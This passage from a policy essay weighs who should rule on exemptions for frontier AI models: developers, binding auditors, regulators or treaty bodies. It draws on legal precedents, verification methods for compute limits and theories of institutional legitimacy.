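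The developer's influence is more direct. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", CalMatters reported. METR's investigation of how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems used $400,000 worth of tokens (the units in which developers sell the use of their models). Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, notes that OpenAI paid for the credits. Few nonprofits could easily pay such a bill themselves, and a developer that can refuse to fund an investigation can influence how deep it goes. OpenAI's funding doesn't show that METR softened its findings.

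California, Illinois and the FRONTIER bill all forbid fees that depend on the result, so an auditor cannot earn a higher fee for a favorable answer. But the auditor can still hope to be hired again next year, which may be worth much more than one fee. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. A levy on developers, collected in a central pool as in Gujarat, would be an obvious choice.

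Allowing developers to choose their auditor also lets them shop for a lenient one, which can get more false claims approved even if every auditor is honest. Suppose five auditors would each independently approve a false claim 20 percent of the time. A developer that could try all five and submit only the best result would get a false claim approved 67 percent of the time (1 − 0.8^5). A law could prevent this by making the developer register each audit before it begins and submit every result, including those of audits it stopped early.

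Notified bodies for medical devices show that the risk is real. In 2012, journalists from the *BMJ* and *The Daily Telegraph* invented a manufacturer and a metal hip implant with flaws like those of an implant that had already harmed patients. They approached several notified bodies and found one willing to approve it. The EU later tightened its rules for medical devices, but fewer notified bodies qualified, and the shortage made manufacturers wait. In 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines for many existing devices to 2027 or 2028, partly to avoid losing products that hospitals needed.

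AI auditing could face the same dilemma with even fewer firms. If only three organizations can assess a frontier model for biological risks, and one has advised the developer, only two would be left for random assignment. Revoking one firm's license would remove a third of the country's capacity for these assessments, so the government might hesitate. The FRONTIER bill would have the Government Accountability Office report each year on whether there are enough IVOs and how independent they are, but the reports wouldn't themselves fix a shortage.

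Many of the people qualified to audit developers have worked for them or may want to. Under AB 1405, an audit firm cannot assign someone who was responsible for the same subject at the developer in the previous 12 months, according to Mondaq (2026). An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after the audit, but the enacted version bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit, according to the bill digests in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor who hopes to join Harrow can therefore apply as soon as the audit ends. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for moves in both directions. Some auditors would miss out on a good job, but binding findings would be easier to trust.

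They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It could inspect a sample of audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. If auditors ruled on exemptions, the public would exercise its remaining control through this body, so its funding and appointments would need as much care as those of a regulator.

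### When the auditor is wrong

The threat of lawsuits could give auditors another reason to be careful, but the FRONTIER bill would largely rule out such suits. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious injury from willful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. An IVO that had followed its legal obligations and the government's guidance could not be guilty of such misconduct.

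Immunity has a practical purpose, because a single catastrophe could cost billions of dollars, far more than any testing firm owns, and few firms would enter the market if one mistake could destroy them. But under the bill, a merely careless IVO would lose its license at worst, and the people harmed by its mistake would get nothing from it. That may be acceptable while IVOs only advise. The case for immunity would be weaker if an IVO's finding released a developer from its safety duties, because the finding would have removed protection from people who had no part in the decision.

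The EU requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless their government accepts the liability. Even so, victims can find it hard to win compensation. The German firm TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise inspections, test devices or examine business records, though it had to act on evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. French courts held TÜV Rheinland liable to some of the women who had received the implants, more than ten years after the fraud came to light.

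A compromise would be to make AI auditors liable for negligence up to a fixed multiple of their fee, with compulsory insurance. If Harrow paid $2 million for an audit and the multiple were 25, the auditor could owe up to $50 million. The insurer would then have a reason to check the auditor's methods and charge careless firms more, though $50 million would not compensate the victims of a disaster. Liability could also make auditors too cautious, since victims could sue them for wrongly granting an exemption, but they would lose nothing by wrongly refusing one. The developer would need a quick appeal, perhaps to a second auditor that the state chose.

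### Exemptions from outside evaluation

Sometimes a developer wants to be exempt from outside evaluation itself. Providers can voluntarily follow the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter calls for qualified independent evaluators to test systemic-risk models, in addition to the providers' own tests. A provider may skip the outside evaluation in two situations.

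One exception applies when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for the risk in question. The reference model must normally have gone through the code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code's safety chapter appeared, and the provider must know enough about it to make the comparison. The new model must not create materially different risk scenarios, must score about the same or lower on relevant light-weight benchmarks, and must have no known differences that could be expected to increase the risk. As under SB 1047, an error about the reference model would carry over to the models compared with it. A reference model that qualified because it was already on the market may never have had an outside evaluation.

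The provider makes the comparison itself and explains it in a report to the AI Office. This is sensible for a minor update, since a full outside evaluation of every small change would waste scarce experts' time. But light-weight benchmarks take little effort partly because they leave out the long attempts to draw out hidden abilities that make outside evaluation worthwhile. An outside evaluator cannot rule on every exemption claim without doing much of the work the exemption is meant to avoid. The AI Office could instead choose one claim in five at random for a full evaluation. A provider with a doubtful claim would then face a real chance of being caught, and four out of five harmless updates would go ahead without delay.

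The other situation is when the provider cannot find a qualified evaluator. It must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. An official can easily check that a provider published a call. It is harder to tell whether the provider wanted anyone to answer, since it sets the fee, the deadline and the level of access. A provider could deter evaluators by offering too little, such as $20,000 for a month of specialist work. Public registers of qualified evaluators would help, because the AI Office could ask the listed firms why they had declined.

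The FRONTIER bill contains a broader exemption of this kind. Very large developers would not have to retain an IVO until a year after the Commerce Department first licensed one with the capacity to take on the work. If no firm qualified, no developer would have to undergo these assessments, however dangerous its models. The delay is understandable, since developers cannot retain an IVO until one is available. A safer rule would have the government's own testers assess the models in the meantime, or at least require developers to keep the records that a later IVO would need.

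Suppose Harrow wants to avoid an outside evaluation of its new model. The model gets almost the same scores on short chemistry benchmarks as the one Harrow released last year, so Harrow declares it similarly safe. None of those benchmarks involves fine-tuning, so they miss what Vale discovered, that the model can complete 6 of the 40 laboratory tasks after further training. Under a binding audit with random assignment, Harrow would pay into a central pool, and a firm it had not chosen would fine-tune the model and probably find the same thing. The auditor could also test how well Harrow prevents its customers from fine-tuning the model, but the law would have to specify whether to count a restriction that Harrow might lift the following month. Otherwise, a private firm would be deciding how much risk the public must accept.

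## Decision by a treaty body

Harrow can ask a court to overturn a regulator's ruling, and a court can fine Harrow for ignoring one. A treaty, however, binds governments, so a government usually claims an exemption on its developer's behalf, and no court automatically has that authority over disputes between states. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states involved have consented, and the United States, China and Russia have not accepted its jurisdiction in advance except under particular treaties.

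The government that would check Harrow's claim at home may therefore argue for it before the treaty body. It may want the exemption for its own purposes, such as military use of the model, and it may withhold evidence that Harrow would be willing to disclose. It can also leave the treaty if it dislikes the body's decision.

### Exceptions that a state judges for itself

Most treaties that restrict governments also have a clause that lets them act to protect their security. Lawyers call this clause a self-judging exception if the government invoking it claims the sole right to interpret it, which amounts to self-declaration.

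The main test of this idea came from trade law. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must relate to nuclear materials or the arms trade, or take place in time of war or another "emergency in international relations". In 2016 Ukraine complained that Russia was restricting the transit of Ukrainian goods to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia replied that it had invoked Article XXI and that nobody could review its decision.

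The three panelists who decided the case, in the WTO's *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), divided the exception into parts:

- Whether there was an emergency was a question of fact, which they decided themselves.
- What Russia's essential security interests were was largely for Russia to say, as long as it acted in good faith and described them clearly enough to show that they were genuine.
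- Whether the restrictions were necessary was also for Russia to say, unless it was implausible that they protected those interests at all.

Russia won because the panel found that an emergency had existed since 2014 and that the restrictions were not implausible as a response. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills noted in *Landmark ruling on the WTO national security exception* that other countries relying on the exception, including the United States and Saudi Arabia, might have to revisit their arguments.

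Russia had been reluctant to name the emergency. It asked the panel a "hypothetical question" about unrest and refugees in a neighboring country, then pointed to a passage in one of Ukraine's trade reports that mentioned the annexation of Crimea. The panel accepted this as a clear enough description of the emergency. It relied on public facts as evidence, such as a United Nations resolution recognizing an armed conflict and other countries' sanctions on Russia.

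A state can fail even this lenient test. In 2020 another WTO panel accepted that Saudi Arabia faced an emergency after breaking off relations with Qatar. But the panel saw no plausible connection between that emergency and Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a company that was pirating a Qatari broadcaster's sports coverage.

The United States told the panel in the Russian case that no part of the exception is reviewable, because there are no legal criteria for judging how a state sees its own security. The drafting history gives this view little support. According to records that the WTO panel cited, the American delegation argued over the question in 1947 and then voted to let each state decide only whether an action was necessary. An American negotiator told the conference that an exception for anything relating to a member's security interests "would permit anything under the sun".

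The American view may prevail in practice anyway. In December 2022, WTO panels ruled against the US steel and aluminum tariffs. TRENDS MENA quoted a US trade spokesman as responding that the WTO had no authority to second-guess a member's response to security threats. The United States could leave such a ruling without effect by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members because the United States keeps blocking appointments. It did so for the 95th time in February 2026 (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

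A month later, the United States asked members in *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) to adopt an official interpretation of the exception. Under the text in *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026), each member would decide for itself whether an action was necessary and whether one of the listed circumstances existed. A panel could only note that the member had invoked the exception. Three quarters of the members would have to vote for the interpretation.

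If an AI treaty copied the approach of the panel in the Russian case, exemptions would be limited mostly by the treaty's list of circumstances that allow them. The plausibility test would stop few claims, because a government can nearly always plausibly link a frontier model to its defense. Outsiders could use public evidence to check a circumstance such as "in time of war", but not one such as "models used only by the armed forces", because the armed forces would hold the evidence.

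The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, gave governments more freedom in its Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. Under Article 3, a party need not apply the convention to activities related to its national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defense at all. It also does not cover research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

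The security clause does not contain the words "which it considers", so a tribunal could decide for itself whether an activity really concerned national security, but the convention creates no tribunal. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or another peaceful method they agree on. A government that invokes the defense exclusion does not have to argue that the duty would have harmed its security. Both exclusions therefore work much like self-judging exceptions, whatever their wording. People in the Council's member states could still complain to the European Court of Human Rights about violations of their rights, but that court does not decide whether a developer should have tested a model.

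### Methyl bromide under the Montreal Protocol

Other treaties have done much better at controlling exemptions. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer, and one of the substances it restricts is methyl bromide, a gas that farmers used to kill pests in soil. Developed countries had to stop producing and importing it by 2005, except for uses that the parties agreed were critical. A claim went through these steps:

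1. Growers applied to their own government, which chose the requests it would support.
2. The government nominated each use and a tonnage. It had to show that losing the gas would significantly disrupt a market and that users had no technically and economically feasible alternative.
3. An international committee of experts, the Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee, reviewed the nomination, asked for missing data, and recommended all, some or none of the amount.
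4. The parties decided at their annual meeting, normally by consensus. Because they set an amount for each year, a government had to keep justifying the use.

For 2005 governments asked for about 18,700 tonnes, and the parties approved about 16,050, a cut of 14 percent. The United States received more than half of the total. Its later exemptions show how the system developed:

| Year | US critical-use exemption (tonnes) | Share of US consumption in 1991 |
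|---|---|---|
| 2005 | about 9,550 | 37% |
| 2007 | about 6,750 | 26% |
| 2009 | about 4,260 | 17% |
| 2011 | about 2,060 | 8% |
| 2013 | about 560 | 2% |
| 2016 | about 235 | 1% |

The United States then stopped asking, and by 2020 the parties were approving less than 100 tonnes a year for all countries together.

At their meeting in November 2003, the parties could not agree on the American request, so they held an extraordinary meeting the following March. They let the United States use 37 percent of the amount it had used in 1991 but limited new production to 30 percent, so the rest had to come from stocks. The United States got most of what it wanted in the first year and much less each year after that.

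Alternatives to the gas improved over the same period, so the committee was not solely responsible for the decline. But the treaty has another exemption, for treating goods for quarantine and before shipment, which governments apply themselves, without nominations or a limit. Methyl bromide use under that exemption has stayed at roughly 10,000 tonnes a year, while use under the exemption that states had to justify to each other has nearly disappeared. Growing trade and importing countries that insist on fumigation explain some of the difference.

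The parties' decisions also had less legal force than they seemed to. The Natural Resources Defense Council sued the US Environmental Protection Agency for allowing more methyl bromide than the parties had agreed to. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that the decisions were political commitments that American courts could not enforce, since Congress had not made them law. A country that joins an AI treaty would need a domestic statute to make the treaty body's rulings binding on its developers.

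The parties could also be lenient at first, because approving a few thousand tonnes too many did limited damage and they could correct the amount the next year. They could approve part of a request, too. An AI treaty body could similarly limit how many customers may use a model, unless the developer had already released the weights.

### Nuclear fuel for submarines

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. The treaty does not forbid nuclear-powered submarines. Navies do not want foreign inspectors aboard, so the IAEA's 1972 model inspection agreement, INFCIRC/153, lets a state withdraw material from inspection for a military use the treaty permits.

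Under paragraph 14, the state tells the IAEA about the activity, confirms that the use does not break any commitment to keep the material for peaceful purposes, and promises not to make weapons with it. The two sides then make an arrangement that specifies, as far as possible, how long or in what circumstances inspections will stop. The state must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material. Inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

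The IAEA's agreement covers timing, procedures and reporting, but not approval of the military activity or access to classified knowledge about it. The agency can therefore control how the exemption operates, but it has no role in deciding whether the state deserves one.

No state had completed such an arrangement when Australia announced in 2021 that it would acquire nuclear-powered submarines with British and American help, under a partnership called AUKUS. The reactors will use weapons-grade uranium. Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel, and it will receive the reactors as sealed units that should not need refueling during the submarines' lives. In 2023 it asked the IAEA to negotiate an arrangement.

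China objects that the drafters of paragraph 14 did not have in mind a transfer of weapons-grade material from countries with nuclear weapons to one without. It wants all interested member states to settle the matter together. Australia and its partners answer that the paragraph is part of Australia's existing agreement, so the IAEA's secretariat can negotiate the terms. In 2022 China proposed a resolution against the plan at the agency's annual conference but withdrew it for lack of support.

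The director general has said that he will send the finished arrangement to the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors for "appropriate action". That phrase leaves open whether the Board must approve the arrangement or may simply take note of it. Negotiations were still under way in 2025. Brazil, which is building a nuclear-powered submarine, has opened talks about a similar arrangement, so Australia's will set a precedent.

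More than fifty years after the IAEA published the rule, states still disagree about who decides. The drafters of an AI treaty could avoid that dispute by stating who decides and by what majority. They would also have a harder problem than the IAEA, whose inspectors can weigh uranium when it returns to inspection. If a government withdraws 50,000 AI chips from inspection for a year, inspectors can count the chips afterwards, but the military may have trained a model on them and copied it to other computers.

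### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans toxic chemicals except for permitted purposes such as industry, medicine and protection against chemical weapons. A state that claims its factory makes pesticides is in effect claiming an exemption. Any other party can contest the claim by demanding a challenge inspection of any site on the state's territory, declared or not.

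The inspection goes ahead unless the convention's Executive Council votes within 12 hours to stop it. The Council may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Stopping an inspection takes three quarters of all 41 members, or 31 votes. The requesting state and the inspected state cannot vote, so if both are on the Council, the inspection goes ahead if nine of the other 39 members do not vote to stop it.

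The inspected state can protect its secrets through "managed access". It may cover equipment, switch off computers or let inspectors into only some rooms, but it must then try to show in another way that it is complying. The Council later considers whether there was a violation and whether the requesting state abused its right to ask for an inspection. If it did, that state may have to pay for the inspection.

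In almost three decades, no state is known to have requested a challenge inspection, although governments have publicly accused each other of keeping chemical weapons. If inspectors find nothing, the state that requested the inspection is embarrassed and may face a request in return. It may also have to reveal how it learned about the site. The threat of an inspection may still have deterred some violations, but nobody can measure that. A voting rule that lets inspections go ahead easily removes only one obstacle, so an AI treaty might need inspectors who can start an inspection themselves or choose some sites at random.

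### Exemptions in proposed AI treaties

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty with explicit exemptions in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from both the American and Chinese inspectors at the training site.

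A technical body could authorize "carveouts" for activities that its director-general considered safe, including safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. A carveout could let a developer exceed the upper limit under supervision or give it a presumption of approval below that limit. Each member of an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, could veto a carveout.

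This would put the burden of proof on the claimant. Under the draft, anyone who trained above the limits without authorization would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. Neither the United States nor China could exempt its own developers over the other's objection.

But the vetoes would also let any Council member block an inspection. Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which it takes 31 votes to stop one. The inspected state would also have to approve the inspectors. So a government that could not win an exemption for its developer could still block a search that might show the developer was breaking the rules. This matters mainly for secret sites, because the draft provides for continuous monitoring of declared data centers.

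Military and intelligence data centers would not be exempt, which makes the proposal stricter than the Council of Europe's convention. Sensitive sites could have more automated checks and admit fewer foreign inspectors, but the technical body would still have to verify that nobody was training forbidden models there. Scher and colleagues concede that different rules for different sites could hurt the agreement if states see them as unfair.

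Other proposals give less detail on individual claims. In the preamble to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft treaty on dangerous AI, the parties state that human-level AI should come only once "the international community is confident" that people can control it. To make this a condition for an exemption, the treaty would have to require a vote to establish that confidence and name a body to declare it. Otherwise, each state could announce that the community was confident enough.

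Scher and Thiergart suggest that an ideal agreement might let developers proceed once an international body had approved a safety case. But they consider the science too immature to rely on this approach, so they use a limit on training compute instead.

Raising the limit for everybody is a kind of general exemption, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines who might decide on it. The treaty could require approval from a council of safety experts. Governments might refuse to join on those terms, because the experts could be more cautious than the governments, or care more about rogue AI and less about unemployment. The council could instead answer narrower questions that the governments had agreed on in advance, such as whether researchers had solved a listed technical problem.

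Narrow questions preserve more national control, but they may miss the real risk. Finke expects companies to work hard to satisfy a condition whatever its purpose, and other actors to try to keep the limits after they are no longer needed. The paper recommends restrictions for a fixed period, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for relaxing them, with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. This postpones the decision about who judges the risk, and that delay may be the only way to get governments to sign.

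### What outsiders could check

A treaty body can rule on a claim only if it can get evidence that both sides trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent sources of such evidence: security features built into AI chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. It concludes that these could eventually let states verify rules on large-scale AI projects, those using thousands of chips for several months. Whistleblower programs and interviews could start soon, but the technical methods would be easy to get around unless much more research is done.

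How well these methods would work depends on the claim:

| Claim | How outsiders could check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "The chips are in this building" | Inspectors count them and install cameras. Later chips could prove their location by how fast they answer distant servers. | Someone who extracts a chip's secret key can fake its location |
| "We used them only for the work we declared" | Inspectors rerun part of the work on computers both sides trust, and compare the total with power use | Few such computers exist |
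| "We have no other data centers" | States track chips from the factory and share intelligence | Small sites are hard to find |
| "The model failed this test" | Secure hardware runs a test both sides have approved on the model actually in use | Current chips may not withstand attacks by a state |
| "The model cannot help build a weapon" | Nobody can check this directly | A failed test may reflect the testers' methods |
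| "We will use it only for medicine" | Staff may report other uses | The same model can serve many purposes |

Even the claims about compute become hard to verify when the limit is low. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a data center with 100,000 chips can perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations a year. Inspectors must account for about 92 percent of that capacity to rule out a secret training run of 10^26 operations. They must account for more than 99.9 percent to rule out a run of 10^24, the limit in MIRI's draft, because the center could finish such a run in about seven hours.

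Scher and Thiergart describe a way to avoid such precise accounting. Inspectors could limit the connections between groups of chips so that the groups can run existing models for users but cannot exchange data fast enough to train a large model together. This limit would suit an exemption for running existing models, since inspectors would not need to see the code or users' questions.

None of these methods would settle a claim about capability or purpose. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could verify that a model used less than a certain amount of compute or scored below a certain level, but someone would still have to decide whether those limits addressed the danger. Purpose would be even harder to verify. A chemical weapons inspector can look for equipment that a pesticide plant would not need, but a model that designs medicines runs on the same chips as one that designs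 poisons.

Many governments could not do even the feasible checks alone. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in safety evaluation, verification and accountability. The assessment left out military AI, where outsiders know least. A shared inspectorate would help smaller countries most, because without one they would have to take the word of whichever large state they trusted more.

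### Who can restrain a government?

The argument for an international body is that a government can gain by granting an exemption that does more harm than good worldwide. Suppose that exempting a developer is worth $2 billion to its home country and creates an expected harm of $10 billion worldwide, of which 5 percent falls at home. The government gains $1.5 billion by granting the exemption, and the rest of the world loses $9.5 billion. Even an honest and competent national regulator might grant it if the law required it to consider only the national interest. On this view, only a body that answers to other countries can take their losses into account.

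A country with a large market can refuse to recognize a foreign exemption without a treaty, as the EU does when it applies its AI Act to American models sold in Europe. But this gives the EU no power over a model that a foreign government keeps for its own use, and little over one whose weights anyone can download. The argument for an international body is much stronger for those models.

An international body does not remove the incentive either. If two countries like the one in the example agree to excuse each other's developers, each gains $1 billion ($2 billion minus two losses of $500 million), and the rest of the world bears $18 billion in expected harm. A council of only the United States and China could make this bargain. Scher and colleagues expect other states with power over AI development to join their Council. Members without a frontier developer would be especially useful because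 they would have less to gain from such a bargain.

Governments will object that a treaty body would learn their secrets. Managed access and automated checks can protect many of them, and under paragraph 14 the IAEA needs no classified knowledge. But restricting what the body may see also restricts what it can decide. Without knowing what a model was for, it could limit a military exemption to a certain number of chips for a certain period, but it could not find that the model was harmless. For secret military models, a treaty body would therefore probably control the size of the exemption and leave the state to judge whether it was justified.

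Powerful states may also veto rulings against them or, like the United States at the WTO, stop the appeals system from working. Treaty drafters can weaken vetoes by letting a ruling stand unless a large majority rejects it, and by barring the states involved from voting, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for inspections. But the United States and China might then refuse to join, and an AI treaty without them would achieve little. MIRI's draft gives them vetoes for that reason. A compromise treaty could let them veto amendments and exemptions, but not inspections.

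Delay is another problem. Ukraine asked for consultations with Russia in September 2016, and the WTO published the panel's report in April 2019, about 31 months later. Deadlines can be much shorter if the treaty names a small group to act, such as the 12 hours allowed for stopping a chemical inspection. MIRI's draft would give a state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. Under the draft, the director-general could change a compute limit immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. If the duties apply until the body rules, delay mostly hurts the state that wants the exemption.

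The hardest objection to answer is that a state can withdraw. The NPT lets a party leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and later tested nuclear weapons. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognize the withdrawal as legitimate. The paper recommends four months' notice for an AI treaty, partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about that long. The notice period is meant to let a party respond before an outsider catches up, but it would also give the other parties time to react to a withdrawal.

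A treaty can deter members from leaving. Under MIRI's draft, states outside the agreement would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them, and the Council could limit chip production so that members could not stockpile chips before leaving. This would put strong pressure on countries that import their chips, but less on the United States, whose companies design most of them, or on China, which is developing its own supply. A treaty body could therefore refuse an exemption to most countries and expect them to comply. Compliance by the two leading AI powers would depend on each believing that if it defied a ruling, the other would do the same.

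Suppose Harrow's government has joined a treaty like MIRI's and asks the technical body to exempt Harrow's model, which used 200 times the maximum compute. The government says that its navy needs the model to plan maintenance and that the details are secret. Inspectors can confirm how much compute Harrow used and, with secure hardware, which weights the navy is running. They can repeat Vale's fine-tuning and see the model complete the same 6 of 40 laboratory tasks. They cannot confirm that the navy will use the model only for maintenance. Vale's government, which sits on the Council, vetoes the exemption. It would have had a commercial reason to do so even if the model had failed every task. Harrow's government could then propose an exemption that ends after six months and requires the model to run on 500 declared chips, with connections too slow for further training. The inspectors could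 check these terms without learning what the navy asks the model.

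## What would make a ruling legitimate

A ruling is legitimate, in the sense used here, if even people who think it is mistaken should accept it. Suppose a decider refuses Harrow's claim to an exemption, and Harrow's engineers are sure the decider misread the tests. Harrow may appeal and criticize the ruling in public, but if the ruling is legitimate, Harrow should comply in the meantime, even if it could get away with ignoring it. If the decider instead grants the claim and that ruling is legitimate, Harrow's competitor Vale should accept it too.

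*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) calls a reason to comply with a rule "content-independent" if it holds whether or not the rule is a good one. A club member who agreed to the club's rules has such a reason to follow them.

A ruling can be legal without being legitimate. If California had enacted SB 1047's limited duty exemption, a developer's certification would have been lawful, but the people exposed to the risk could still have asked why they should have to accept the developer's own judgment. Legitimacy also differs from accuracy. If a regulator flipped a coin and happened to be right, neither Harrow nor Vale would have been given a reason to accept the result. A careful panel can also be wrong, and its ruling can still deserve compliance until it is overturned.

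Public trust is easy to confuse with legitimacy. Buchanan and Keohane distinguish between an institution having the right to rule and being widely believed to have it. People may trust a dishonest auditor for years, for example. The belief still matters in practice, because an institution gets little cooperation if few people think it has the right to rule.

### Impartiality

James Madison wrote in *Federalist* No. 10 (1787) that "no man is allowed to be a judge in his own cause". Applied to exemptions, the argument runs:

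1. People who disagree with a ruling have reason to accept it only if the decider weighed their interests fairly.
2. A decider with a large stake in the answer will tend to favor its own side, often without noticing.
3. The people who bear the risk usually cannot check whether it did.
4. Therefore, nobody with a large stake should decide.

The main objection is that the people who know enough to decide often have a stake in the decision. Adrian Vermeule, a law professor, argued in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012) that constitutions often break Madison's rule because following it would sacrifice too much expertise or independence. The US Congress, for example, sets its own pay. AI experts are few enough that this is a real problem. According to the author notes in the Carnegie paper by Ziosi and colleagues, one of the writers now works for California's emergency agency and another for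 Anthropic, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI. These ties don't show that any of them is biased, but a law that excluded everyone with such ties would exclude many of the people able to judge Harrow's tests.

Whoever decides must be impartial and also able to assess the model. A retired schoolteacher with no shares in any AI company would be impartial about Harrow's model but unable to assess it.

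### Democratic authorization

In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished "input" legitimacy, or government by the people, from "output" legitimacy, or government for the people. The input argument about exemptions is that an exemption puts a risk on people who never individually agreed to it, and nobody has a natural right to do that to others. If people disagree about which risks to allow, the fair way to settle it is a process in which each has an equal say, so whoever decides on exemptions must get their power from such a process.

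John Locke thought that a legislature could not pass on its power. *Vindicating the Nondelegation Doctrine* (2025), published by the Cato Institute, applies the idea to the United States: Congress received its power from the people and cannot transfer it without their consent. Taken strictly, this would require Congress to vote on every exemption, which is hardly practical when developers release new models every few months.

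Once a legislature delegates, the connection to voters weakens with each step. Voters elect a legislature, which creates an agency, which licenses an auditor, which assigns two chemists to Harrow's file. Buchanan and Keohane argue that the popular will eventually plays only a nominal role in how officials use their power. They make this point about ordinary governments and consider the problem worse in international bodies, which add more steps.

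### Fair procedure

The political scientist Vivien Schmidt added a third term, "throughput", to Scharpf's pair in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013). Throughput is the quality of the process between the public's input and the policy output, including how open, accountable and competent it is.

Procedure matters most to the losing side. Harrow can demand a standard published in advance, a hearing, reasons for the decision and an appeal, though not a favorable ruling. These let it see that its evidence was considered and point out mistakes. Vale and the public could demand much the same when Harrow wins. There is some evidence that people judge authorities by their procedures. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. Their views of the police and courts depended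 more on whether they thought the procedures were fair than on whether they got what they wanted. But Tyler measured perceived fairness, and a clever institution could make an unfair procedure seem fair.

The objection to relying on procedure is that a decider can follow every step and still apply a bad standard or ignore the facts, as happened with some of the American tariff exclusions. Schmidt herself argues that good throughput cannot make up for poor input or output, although a corrupt or secretive process can discredit both.

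### Good results

The philosopher Joseph Raz argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is normally justified if people do what they already have reason to do more successfully by following it than by trusting their own judgment. Harrow already has reason not to endanger strangers, so if a regulator judges the danger better than Harrow does, Harrow should defer to it, even when Harrow feels sure.

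Buchanan and Keohane hold that an institution's legitimacy is in doubt if a feasible alternative would do significantly more good without excessive costs of switching. For exemptions, one alternative is to grant none. In the earlier invented example, granting none would have done less harm than a decider that caught only 80 percent of the false claims. Such a decider would have a weak claim to legitimacy based on its results, however honest it was.

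But results are hardest to observe where they matter most. Like the private regulators discussed earlier, a careless decider could go many years without a disaster.

Buchanan and Keohane propose an indirect test for cases like this. Outsiders who can't tell whether an institution works can usually tell whether it releases the information they would need to find out. If it persistently refuses, they should presume it is illegitimate. For exemptions, this test is useful against a regulator that never publishes its reasons, but it is less fair to one that withholds instructions for making a weapon.

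### How the grounds conflict

Few institutions would satisfy all four grounds completely. Buchanan and Keohane treat their own substantive criteria as matters of degree, so that an institution's claim is stronger the more of them it meets and the better it meets them. The same approach seems sensible here:

| Decider | Impartiality | Democratic authorization | Fair procedure | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
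| Developer | Poor, since it gains from the exemption | Only that a law lets it decide | Usually none for outsiders | Knows most, but judges its own evidence |
| Objectors, if they have a veto | Poor for rivals, better for researchers | Little | None, unless they must give reasons | Would block many true claims |
| Regulator | Fair, unless the government has its own stake | Strong | Good for developers, weaker for everyone else | Depends on staff and testing |
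| Binding auditor | Depends on who chooses and pays it | Indirect, through its license | Depends on what the law requires | Can hire experts, with a mixed record in other fields |
| Treaty body | No single country controls it, but members can bargain | The weakest connection to voters | Can be good, but is often slow | Good at counting chips, poor at judging purposes |

The most familiar conflict is between expertise and accountability. Suppose a panel of scientists would decide 95 of 100 claims correctly and an elected board only 85, but voters can remove only the board. Whether the panel's rulings are more legitimate than the board's depends on whether good results matter more than authorization.

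Dividing the work between a legislature and the panel would help a little. The legislature could set the highest acceptable chance that a claim is false, which means weighing a developer's lost revenue against other people's deaths. The panel would then estimate that chance for each claim. It would still have some hidden discretion, because moving an estimate from 0.4 to 0.6 percent could change the outcome, and few outsiders could tell whether the change was justified.

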